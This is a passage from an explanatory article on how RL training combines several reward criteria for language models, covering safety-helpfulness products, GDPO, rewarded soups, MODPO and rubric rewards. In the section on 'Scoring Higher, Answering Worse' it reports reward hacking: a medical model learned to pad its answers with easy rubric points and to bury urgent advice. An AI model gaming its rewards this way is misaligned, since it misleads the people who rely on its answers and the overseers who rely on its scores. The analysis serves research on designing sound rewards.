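| General guidance | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.60 |
| Guidance with one risky detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.63 |

Full instructions score zero, however helpful they are. The product would also select policy C from the earlier example, since C scores 0.20 while A and B score 0. But a product still allows some compensation, because in the last row the extra helpfulness outweighs a mild violation. A product is therefore looser than the aim Yuan and colleagues describe, which is to maximise helpfulness within safety constraints.

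Multiplying the scores also penalises risk only lightly. A severe violation gets 0, the same as a safe but completely useless answer. Suppose general guidance reliably earns 0.6, while a fuller answer earns 1 if the grader considers it safe and 0 otherwise. By this formula alone, the fuller answer has the higher average reward whenever the chance of a severe violation is below 40%. Taking the logarithm of the product, as Wang and colleagues' transform does with probabilities, would penalise a safety score near zero far more heavily.

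OpenAI compared the new training with refusal training on two otherwise identical models, similar to o4-mini. Human reviewers, who didn't see the content policy, rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They rated the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%. The share of answers they called clearly unsafe was a third lower for the new model. Safety on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses also improved in automatic grading, which used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users.

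Helpfulness, as scored by the same grader, rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of this gain comes from the scale itself, on which a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety advice scores 2. Safety fell slightly on malicious prompts about illegal activity, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably less severe.

These results are good evidence for the new training as a whole, but not for multiplying the scores in particular. OpenAI also changed the example answers that the model imitated before reinforcement learning, and the method used for comparison rewarded correct refusals rather than a weighted sum of helpfulness and safety. Testing multiplication alone would require keeping the examples and graders the same and changing only the formula.

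### Why normalisation matters

Even a well-chosen sum of rewards can lose information before it reaches the policy, because GRPO usually divides the difference between a response's total reward and its group's average by the group's standard deviation. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out this problem in *GDPO*, a method from Nvidia.

Suppose responses are sampled in groups of two, and each response gets a reward of 0 or 1 on each of two criteria. In one group the total rewards are 0 and 1, and in another they are 0 and 2. The totals differ from their average by 0.5 in the first group and by 1 in the second, but the standard deviation also doubles. Dividing by it gives both groups advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, so the policy learns no more from a response that succeeds on both criteria than from one that succeeds on only one.

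GDPO normalises each reward separately before adding:

$$A^{(j)} = \sum_{k} w_k \, \frac{r_k^{(j)} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

Here $j$ is the response, $k$ is the criterion, and the mean and standard deviation are over the group. With weights of 1, the first group still gets −0.71 and +0.71, but the second gets −1.41 and +1.41. A final step normalises the results over the whole training batch, so that adding criteria doesn't make the updates larger.

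GDPO does not preserve every difference between responses. Liu and colleagues give an example with three responses that all total 1, where the first two satisfy one criterion and the third satisfies the other. Under their formula with equal weights, each response's two normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel. The advantages are therefore zero, as in GRPO, contrary to their claim that GDPO makes them non-zero.

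Separate normalisation also discards the size of a difference. Suppose two responses score 2.0 and 2.1 for correctness, and 1 and 0 for format. Their totals are 3.0 and 2.1, so the first response gets the higher advantage under GRPO. Under GDPO, the 0.1 difference in correctness counts as much as the second response's complete failure on format, so both responses get an advantage of zero. Larger groups usually make this less extreme. Separate normalisation does, however, stop a reward with a wide range of values from dominating one with a narrow range.

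In a tool-calling task, the models had to choose the right software functions and follow a required format. Averaged over five training runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would also distinguish the two groups in the example, but models trained that way never learned the format at all.

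The researchers also trained models to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. The next table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on AIME, a difficult school competition.

| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only for correct answers | 53.3% | 29.2% |
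| GDPO, length reward only for correct answers | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The contest has only 30 problems a year, so gaps of two or three points could be due to chance. On easier tests the two methods were about equally accurate, though GDPO kept slightly more answers within the limit.

The last two rows address a different problem. A model can learn to write short answers much faster than it can learn to solve hard problems, so the model collected the length reward first and became less accurate. Lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed this. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better, because a short wrong answer then earned nothing. Since both rewards are 0 or 1, this is the same as multiplying the length reward by the correctness reward. After this change, adjusting the weight had a more predictable effect.

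Other developers soon adopted GDPO. *APE* (2026) uses it to train models that improve prompts for image generators, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it for a search agent. Liu and colleagues tested GDPO only with rewards checked by programs, so their results don't show how well it works with learned reward models. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to every response in a group, dividing by the small standard deviation could amplify noise.

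### Leaving the trade-off open until use

A weighted sum produces one policy for each set of weights. With three criteria and weights in steps of 0.1, a developer who wanted every combination would need 66 training runs. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, need only three. They train one policy per criterion, all from the same starting model, and then average the policies' parameters:

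$$\theta = \sum_{k} \lambda_k \theta_k$$

Here $\theta_k$ contains the parameters of the policy trained on criterion $k$, and the proportions $\lambda_k$ add up to 1. Anyone who has the separate policies can choose the proportions without further training. The combined model is no larger or slower than a single policy.

Averaging the parameters of separately trained policies can work because policies that start from the same pretrained model stay fairly close to each other during training. Averaging two unrelated networks would normally produce nonsense. Rame and colleagues consider the averaging successful if the averaged policy scores at least as high on each criterion as the same average of the separate policies' scores. But a developer could get that average score just by picking one of the policies at random for each request. So the averaged policy is useful only if it scores higher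 than this random choice, or if its individual responses are better compromises.

With LLaMA-7B, soups did better than this baseline on the tasks Rame and colleagues tried, and came close to policies trained separately on each weighted sum. They measured the area between each method's results and an ideal point, so a smaller number is better. For news summaries, with one reward for completeness and one for factuality, soups scored 0.367 and the separately trained policies scored 0.340. For summaries of Reddit posts, soups scored 1.176 and the separately trained policies scored 1.186.

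These figures come from the same reward models used for training, so they don't show whether people would notice the compromise. The chat assistant's four reward models all judged whether an answer was adequate, so they were easier to combine than scores for criteria that conflict.

Another approach makes each training run cheaper. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) introduced multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), which extends DPO to a weighted sum of rewards. DPO relies on the fact that, at the exact optimum, a response's reward equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant for the prompt. If the reward is $w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2$, solving for $r_1$ gives

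$$r_1 = \frac{1}{w_1}\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - w_2 r_2\Big) + \text{constant}$$

Substituting this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss for comparisons on the first criterion gives a loss that trains the policy directly, so only the second criterion needs a reward model. If the first criterion is helpfulness and the second is safety, the $w_2 r_2$ term reduces how strongly the policy has to favour a chosen response that is more helpful but less safe than the rejected one.

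In theory, MODPO has the same optimum as reinforcement learning on the weighted sum. It still needs a separate training run and stored policy for each set of weights. The paper's experiments covered at most three criteria and did not include multi-turn conversations or mathematical reasoning.

A single model can instead take the desired trade-off as an input, as the robots trained on named criteria did. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to image generators. For each pair of images, it records which one won on each of five criteria: the human choice and four automatic scores, including beauty and match to the prompt. Its method, MCDPO, gives the model this list of wins, losses and ties during DPO. The model can then learn about both criteria from a pair in which one image is prettier but the other fits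 the prompt better, whereas ordinary DPO would teach it to prefer everything about the overall winner.

With MCDPO, a user generating an image can ask for wins on all the criteria or only some. On one test set, six automatic measures scored MCDPO's images above those of the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 model 81% of the time on average. Ordinary DPO on the same amount of data reached 67%, and averaging the parameters of separately trained DPO models reached about 65%. DPO trained only on pairs without conflicts between criteria reached 79%. Leaving out the conflicting pairs therefore gave most of the gain, but it discarded 82% of the data, which MCDPO could use.

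The controls worked unevenly. Asking only for beauty raised the win rate on beauty from 92% to 96% but lowered the win rate on matching the prompt from 58% to 49%. Asking only for a match to the prompt raised the win rate on matching from 58% to only 59%. Training took 16 hours on one A100 graphics processor for the smaller model and 32 for the larger one, but the developer also has to score every training pair on every criterion. Jang and colleagues tested the method only on images, and they acknowledge that errors in the automatic scores limit how well it can work.

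Rame and colleagues argue that choosing the trade-off after training is fairer and more transparent than having engineers choose it beforehand, because people can see what each setting does. But the developer still chooses the criteria and the reward models. Whoever controls the proportions can also turn a criterion off. In a soup of one helpful policy and one harmless policy, setting the helpful policy's proportion to 1 gives the policy trained only to be helpful. A developer could let users adjust length or tone while keeping control of harmlessness.

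## What have written rubrics shown about adding up criteria?

HelpSteer2's annotators rated every response on the same five criteria, whatever the prompt. Since 2025 many developers have instead trained on rubrics, which list criteria for a single prompt. If a parent writes that her two-month-old has a fever, one criterion could be that the answer says to get medical help straight away. Anyone can read the rubric and see what the reward is for. But the criteria still have to be combined into one number, and several experiments in 2026 kept the rubric fixed and changed only how they were combined.

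### From a checklist to a reward

Each criterion $i$ has a weight $w_i$, which is negative for something the response should avoid. The policy writes several responses to the prompt. A language model acting as judge then decides whether each response fits the criterion ($s_i = 1$) or not ($s_i = 0$). The usual reward is

$$R = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\, w_i > 0} w_i}\right)$$

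Dividing by the sum of the positive weights makes 1 the highest possible reward on every prompt, however long its rubric. Clipping turns negative totals into 0. The reward arrives once, at the end of the response, so a rubric separates criteria but doesn't locate errors the way human-marked spans do.

Building a reward from a rubric doesn't require anyone to compare two responses. Physicians wrote about 11 criteria per conversation for HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 medical conversations. Language models wrote the criteria in RubricHub, a training dataset. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had several models propose criteria and another model merge the lists, keeping the criteria that most of the lists shared. Using models to write criteria takes less human work, but the reward's priorities then depend on a model's prediction of what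 people care about.

Two papers from 2025 helped establish the approach. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues had a model turn each instruction into a checklist, then scored responses against it to choose better and worse ones for DPO. Of the methods they tested on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, only this one improved results on all five benchmarks. It gained 4 points on FollowBench and 6 on InFoBench, which both test instruction following, and 3 on Arena-Hard.

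In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues compared adding up scores for each rubric item with having the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall score. Their best version beat training on a judge's direct ratings by up to 31% on HealthBench, in relative terms, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The overall score did at least as well as the sum, an early hint that adding up the items might be a weak point.

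### How easy criteria make up for a hard one

Suppose the rubric for the baby's fever has one critical criterion, advising medical help straight away, with a weight of 5, and four minor criteria, such as explaining how to take a temperature, with a weight of 2 each. A response that meets only the four minor criteria scores 8/13, or 0.62. A response that meets the critical criterion and one minor one scores 7/13, or 0.54, so it ranks lower even though it is less dangerous.

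Giving the urgent-help criterion a weight above 8, the total for the minor criteria, would fix this. In a rubric with thirty criteria, the weight would have to be very large. Even then, a policy trained with reinforcement learning tends to learn the easy criteria first. Suppose the same amount of training could raise the share of responses that recommend urgent help from 20% to 25%, or raise the share that meet each minor criterion from 50% to 90%. With the original weights, the first change adds 0.25 points out of 13 and the second adds 3.2.

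*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports how this affected a medical model. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts, using a weighted sum of criteria as the reward, then measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score, based on the criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness is scored on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training. These include whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in other text.

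Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained policy wrote about four times as much as the untrained one. In reply to "My baby has a fever", it wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that prompt.

A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored both measures, so clinicians might disagree with the figures. But when two judge models were shown the answers without any rubric, both preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of comparisons. Training on the sum also lowered appropriateness by 11 points in science and 7 in dialogue, but raised it by 16 in writing.

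The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and recorded how the reward changed. Paraphrasing an answer changed the reward by about one point, so smaller changes mean little.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
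| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Under the weighted sum, mentioning something relevant raised the score a lot, while removing the most important advice barely lowered it. This allows a form of reward hacking in which the policy gets a higher reward by collecting easy points, even if the judge assesses every criterion correctly.

### Changing only the aggregation

The other two columns come from the researchers' attempts to fix the problem. They had a model sort each rubric into two to five groups that follow the phases of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding what the patient should do next. A response earns the combined weight of a group's criteria if it meets all of them, and nothing otherwise. In one version, the criteria kept their original wording. In the full method, ProRubric, the model also rewrote each group as a single description, with a clause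 naming a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's reward.

| Reward for training Qwen3-4B | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
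| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

These are averages over three training runs. Grouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which is good evidence that adding up the criteria caused part of the loss. Length alone doesn't explain the loss, because the lower limit made answers 42% shorter, which by rough arithmetic is shorter than ProRubric's, yet appropriateness hardly improved.

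Asking the judge for one overall score after it had read the whole rubric worked as well as ProRubric, and so did a version that gave partial credit for each group (36.3). Strictness therefore doesn't seem to explain the improvement, and the researchers don't claim that all-or-nothing grouping is the better rule. In all the successful versions, the judge no longer scores each criterion in isolation. An overall judgement can lose information about individual criteria, as holistic rewards do, but here scoring the criteria separately lost information that a judge could still take into account when it saw the full list.

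Grouping or overall scoring helped much less in science. It recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric, so the rewritten wording probably mattered there too.

The untrained model still scored higher on appropriateness than the models trained with any of these rewards, partly because it gave cautious answers that left out most of what the rubrics asked for. Training the model to imitate RubricHub's example answers, with no reinforcement learning, worked better on this medical task than any of the rewards. It raised appropriateness to 66.3 and coverage to about the same level as ProRubric. But it also lowered accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, by 5.7 points, while ProRubric left it almost unchanged.

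### Equal weights with unequal influence

The weights in a rubric may not describe how much each criterion really counts. Many judges give a continuous score instead of a yes or no, usually the logarithm of the probability of "yes" minus that of "no". Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's gain as

$$\Delta_k = \mathbb{E}[D_k \mid \text{met}] - \mathbb{E}[D_k \mid \text{not met}]$$

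where $D_k$ is the judge's score. A criterion with weight $w_k$ then affects the average reward in proportion to $w_k \Delta_k$.

For example, a judge might be very sure about whether an answer uses bullet points, scoring 12 if it does and −12 if it doesn't. It might be less sure about whether the diagnosis is right, scoring 3 or −3. With equal weights, a response with bullet points and a wrong diagnosis totals 9, while one with the right diagnosis and no bullet points totals −9. The criterion that is easier to check decides which response scores higher, although nobody chose to make it more important.

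The researchers used the true labels to rescale the scores so that every criterion had the same gain, but this correction made the rankings worse. With Mistral-7B as judge, the share of response groups ranked in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on PointRubric, a dataset with a label for each criterion. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the judge's random errors on that criterion.

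Their own method limits extreme scores instead. For each prompt, it splits all the judge's scores into a low and a high cluster, takes the median of each, and moves any score outside the range between them to the nearer median. In the example, limits of −3 and 3 would make the two responses tie. On PointRubric, the method raised the share of correctly ordered groups to 77.2%.

The effect on training was larger. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on writing prompts with 31 or 32 criteria each. Its score on WritingBench, a test of long-form writing, rose from 43.3 to 45.8 when trained on raw scores, 48.5 on probabilities and 52.2 on limited scores. They didn't train a model on plain yes-or-no verdicts, which would also have removed extreme scores.

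These experiments don't test whether adding up criteria preserves their priorities, because the "true" ranking just counts how many criteria a response meets. PointRubric's official importance weights lowered accuracy in four of ten settings, and the researchers concluded that such weights aren't reliable. But weights that favour important criteria should produce different rankings from a count that treats all criteria alike.

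### Gates on essential criteria

A developer can protect a critical criterion by giving no reward to a response that fails it. Yu and colleagues label each criterion essential or additional. A response gets zero if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two of them, and otherwise it gets the weighted sum. In the fever example, the response without the urgent advice gets 0 and the other still gets 0.54.

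Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that answers questions about images, on three datasets. Its average over 15 benchmarks was 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2, compared with 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 for training that checked only the final answer. The comparison method had no rubric, and they changed several other things along with the gate, including how they checked the criteria, so the gains of 0.8 to 1.7 points don't show whether the gate was better than a weighted sum.

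In *Focal Reward*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared strict rules with sums of criterion scores, using the same rubrics and judge. One rule rejected any response that failed a hard requirement, and another based the reward on the lowest-scoring criterion. The table gives averages over six benchmarks.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.8 | 50.0 | 54.4 |
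| Veto | 40.2 | 53.7 | 61.4 |
| Lowest score | 40.6 | 54.0 | 61.3 |
| Sum with equal weights | 43.5 | 58.0 | 65.5 |
| Sum with weights chosen by GPT-4o | 43.3 | 58.6 | 66.4 |

Both strict rules scored about 3 to 5 points below plain sums at every size. One likely reason is that strict rules often give every response in a group the same reward, which leaves GRPO with no differences to learn from. If the policy meets each of six criteria half the time, independently, only one response in 64 meets all six. In a group of eight responses, there is an 88% chance that none does and all eight get zero. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* put all the criteria into a single group, every response got the same reward in about two thirds of the sampled groups of responses.

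Strict rules also make the judge's errors matter more. Yu and colleagues' judge was right on 95.0% of individual criteria. If its errors were independent and equally likely in both directions, a response that met four essential criteria would still fail the gate about 19% of the time. If the criteria were added up instead, the same error would lower the score only by that criterion's share.

The opposite error lets a bad response through. To reduce such errors, the researchers had the model only extract a value from the response, such as a number or a date, and used a program to compare it with the hidden correct value. On answers designed to win undeserved credit, their judge wrongly gave credit 18.0% of the time with the program and 21.2% without it. But many essential criteria, such as whether the urgent advice is clear enough, have no value that a program could check.

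### Criteria that depend on one another

Sometimes a criterion matters only if the response meets another one. Citing evidence deserves little credit if the claims are false, and leaving out a medical disclaimer is a fault only in an answer that gives medical advice. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, had a model draw these dependencies as a graph for each rubric, before training. If $p_i$ is the judge's score for criterion $i$, between 0 and 1, the adjusted score is

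$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \text{Pa}(i)} \big(\hat q_j + (1 - \hat q_j)\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

Here $\text{Pa}(i)$ contains the criteria that $i$ depends on, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of $i$'s credit that remains if criterion $j$ fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if criterion $i$ doesn't apply without $j$. Suppose the judge gives a response 0.9 for citing evidence and 0.1 for factual accuracy, which is a strong prerequisite for the evidence criterion. The score for evidence drops to $0.9 \times (0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2)$, or about 0.25. The final reward is the usual weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

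The rules give different results in the fever example. The third row assumes that the critical criterion shares a group with two minor ones, and the last row treats it as a strong prerequisite for all four.

| Rule | Misses the critical criterion, meets the other four | Meets the critical criterion and one other |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| One group that must hold | 0 | 0 |
| Two groups that must each hold | 0.31 | 0 |
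| Gate on the critical criterion | 0 | 0.54 |
| Dependence with $\lambda = 0.2$ | 0.12 | 0.54 |

Grouping can still score the dangerous response higher because it treats every criterion in a group as essential. If a response already fails a group for a minor reason, also leaving out the critical advice doesn't lower that group's score any further. This may be why deleting the key advice lowered the score so little in the grouped version of the medical rubrics. The last two rules rank the responses correctly, but only if someone has marked the right criterion as essential or as a prerequisite.

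Lv and colleagues trained two models with GRPO and averaged each model's scores on medical, writing and legal tasks. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 66.4 with the weighted sum, 64.0 with a hard gate based on the same graph, and 72.6 with their method. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 66.6, 64.1 and 73.9, in the same order.

Their hard gate may have been a weak competitor, because it kept only 23% of the credit that human annotators judged to be deserved, compared with 65% for the softer rule. The graph does seem to matter, because randomly rearranging its links lowered the HealthBench score to slightly below that of a plain sum. Two annotators judged 91.7% of 180 sampled links valid, though they didn't check for missing ones.

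Writing each condition into the criterion's text, while still using an ordinary sum, produced about half of the full method's gain. It raised the average over both models from 66.5 to 70.2, and the full method raised it to 73.3. The full method also can't represent alternatives, such as when an answer should recommend either of two treatments.

### Shifting the emphasis during training

Huang and colleagues' method still adds up the criterion scores but changes their weights during training. For each prompt, it estimates how well the better responses already meet each criterion, as a share $P_k$ of the maximum score, and multiplies that criterion's original weight by roughly $(1 - P_k)^2$. It then rescales the weights so their total stays the same.

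In the fever example, suppose good responses average 20% on the critical criterion and 90% on the minor ones. Before rescaling, the critical weight falls from 5 to 3.2 and each minor weight from 2 to 0.02, so the minor criteria can no longer make up for missing advice. However, the method lowers a criterion's weight as responses come to meet it, even if the criterion is important. Once the average on the critical criterion reaches 95%, its weight drops to 0.0125, below that of a single minor criterion. If the policy then began to miss the critical criterion more often, the weight would rise again, but only after the average had fallen.

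On average across the six benchmarks, the method beat the best fixed sum by 2.2 points on Qwen2.5-7B, 1.4 on Qwen3-8B and 2.5 on Qwen3-30B-A3B. On general prompts, the smallest model passed 47.4% of the criteria that were originally hard for it, compared with 39.2% with fixed weights. Its responses were also about 20% shorter, which suggests less padding.

In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) sort criteria into accuracy, completeness, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality, and train on one group at a time instead of adding the groups together. Within a group they still use a weighted sum. Training this way raised the score on 1,000 HealthBench conversations set aside for testing from 0.556 to 0.576 for Qwen3-1.7B, 0.690 to 0.716 for the 4B model, 0.750 to 0.761 for the 8B model and 0.762 to 0.788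 for the 14B model.

They explain the gain by showing that the total score varies less between responses than the separate scores do, with a variance of 0.10 compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for the five groups. This can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels a uniform reduction in spread. Responses that differ can also get similar totals, as when one is more accurate and another more complete, whereas training on accuracy alone would distinguish them. The order of the groups also affected the results, perhaps because later stages partly undo earlier ones.

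The papers by Lv, Huang and Lan and their colleagues all report scores on HealthBench, which is itself scored as a weighted sum. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the same kind of score rose while the answers became less appropriate, so a higher score doesn't show that a method protects critical criteria. Lv and colleagues also ran a blind comparison. Excluding ties, people preferred the answers from Lv and colleagues' model to those from the model trained on a plain sum 72.9% of the time. But these people judged how well the answers seemed to fit the rubric, and they lacked the expertise to check whether the answers were medically or legally correct.
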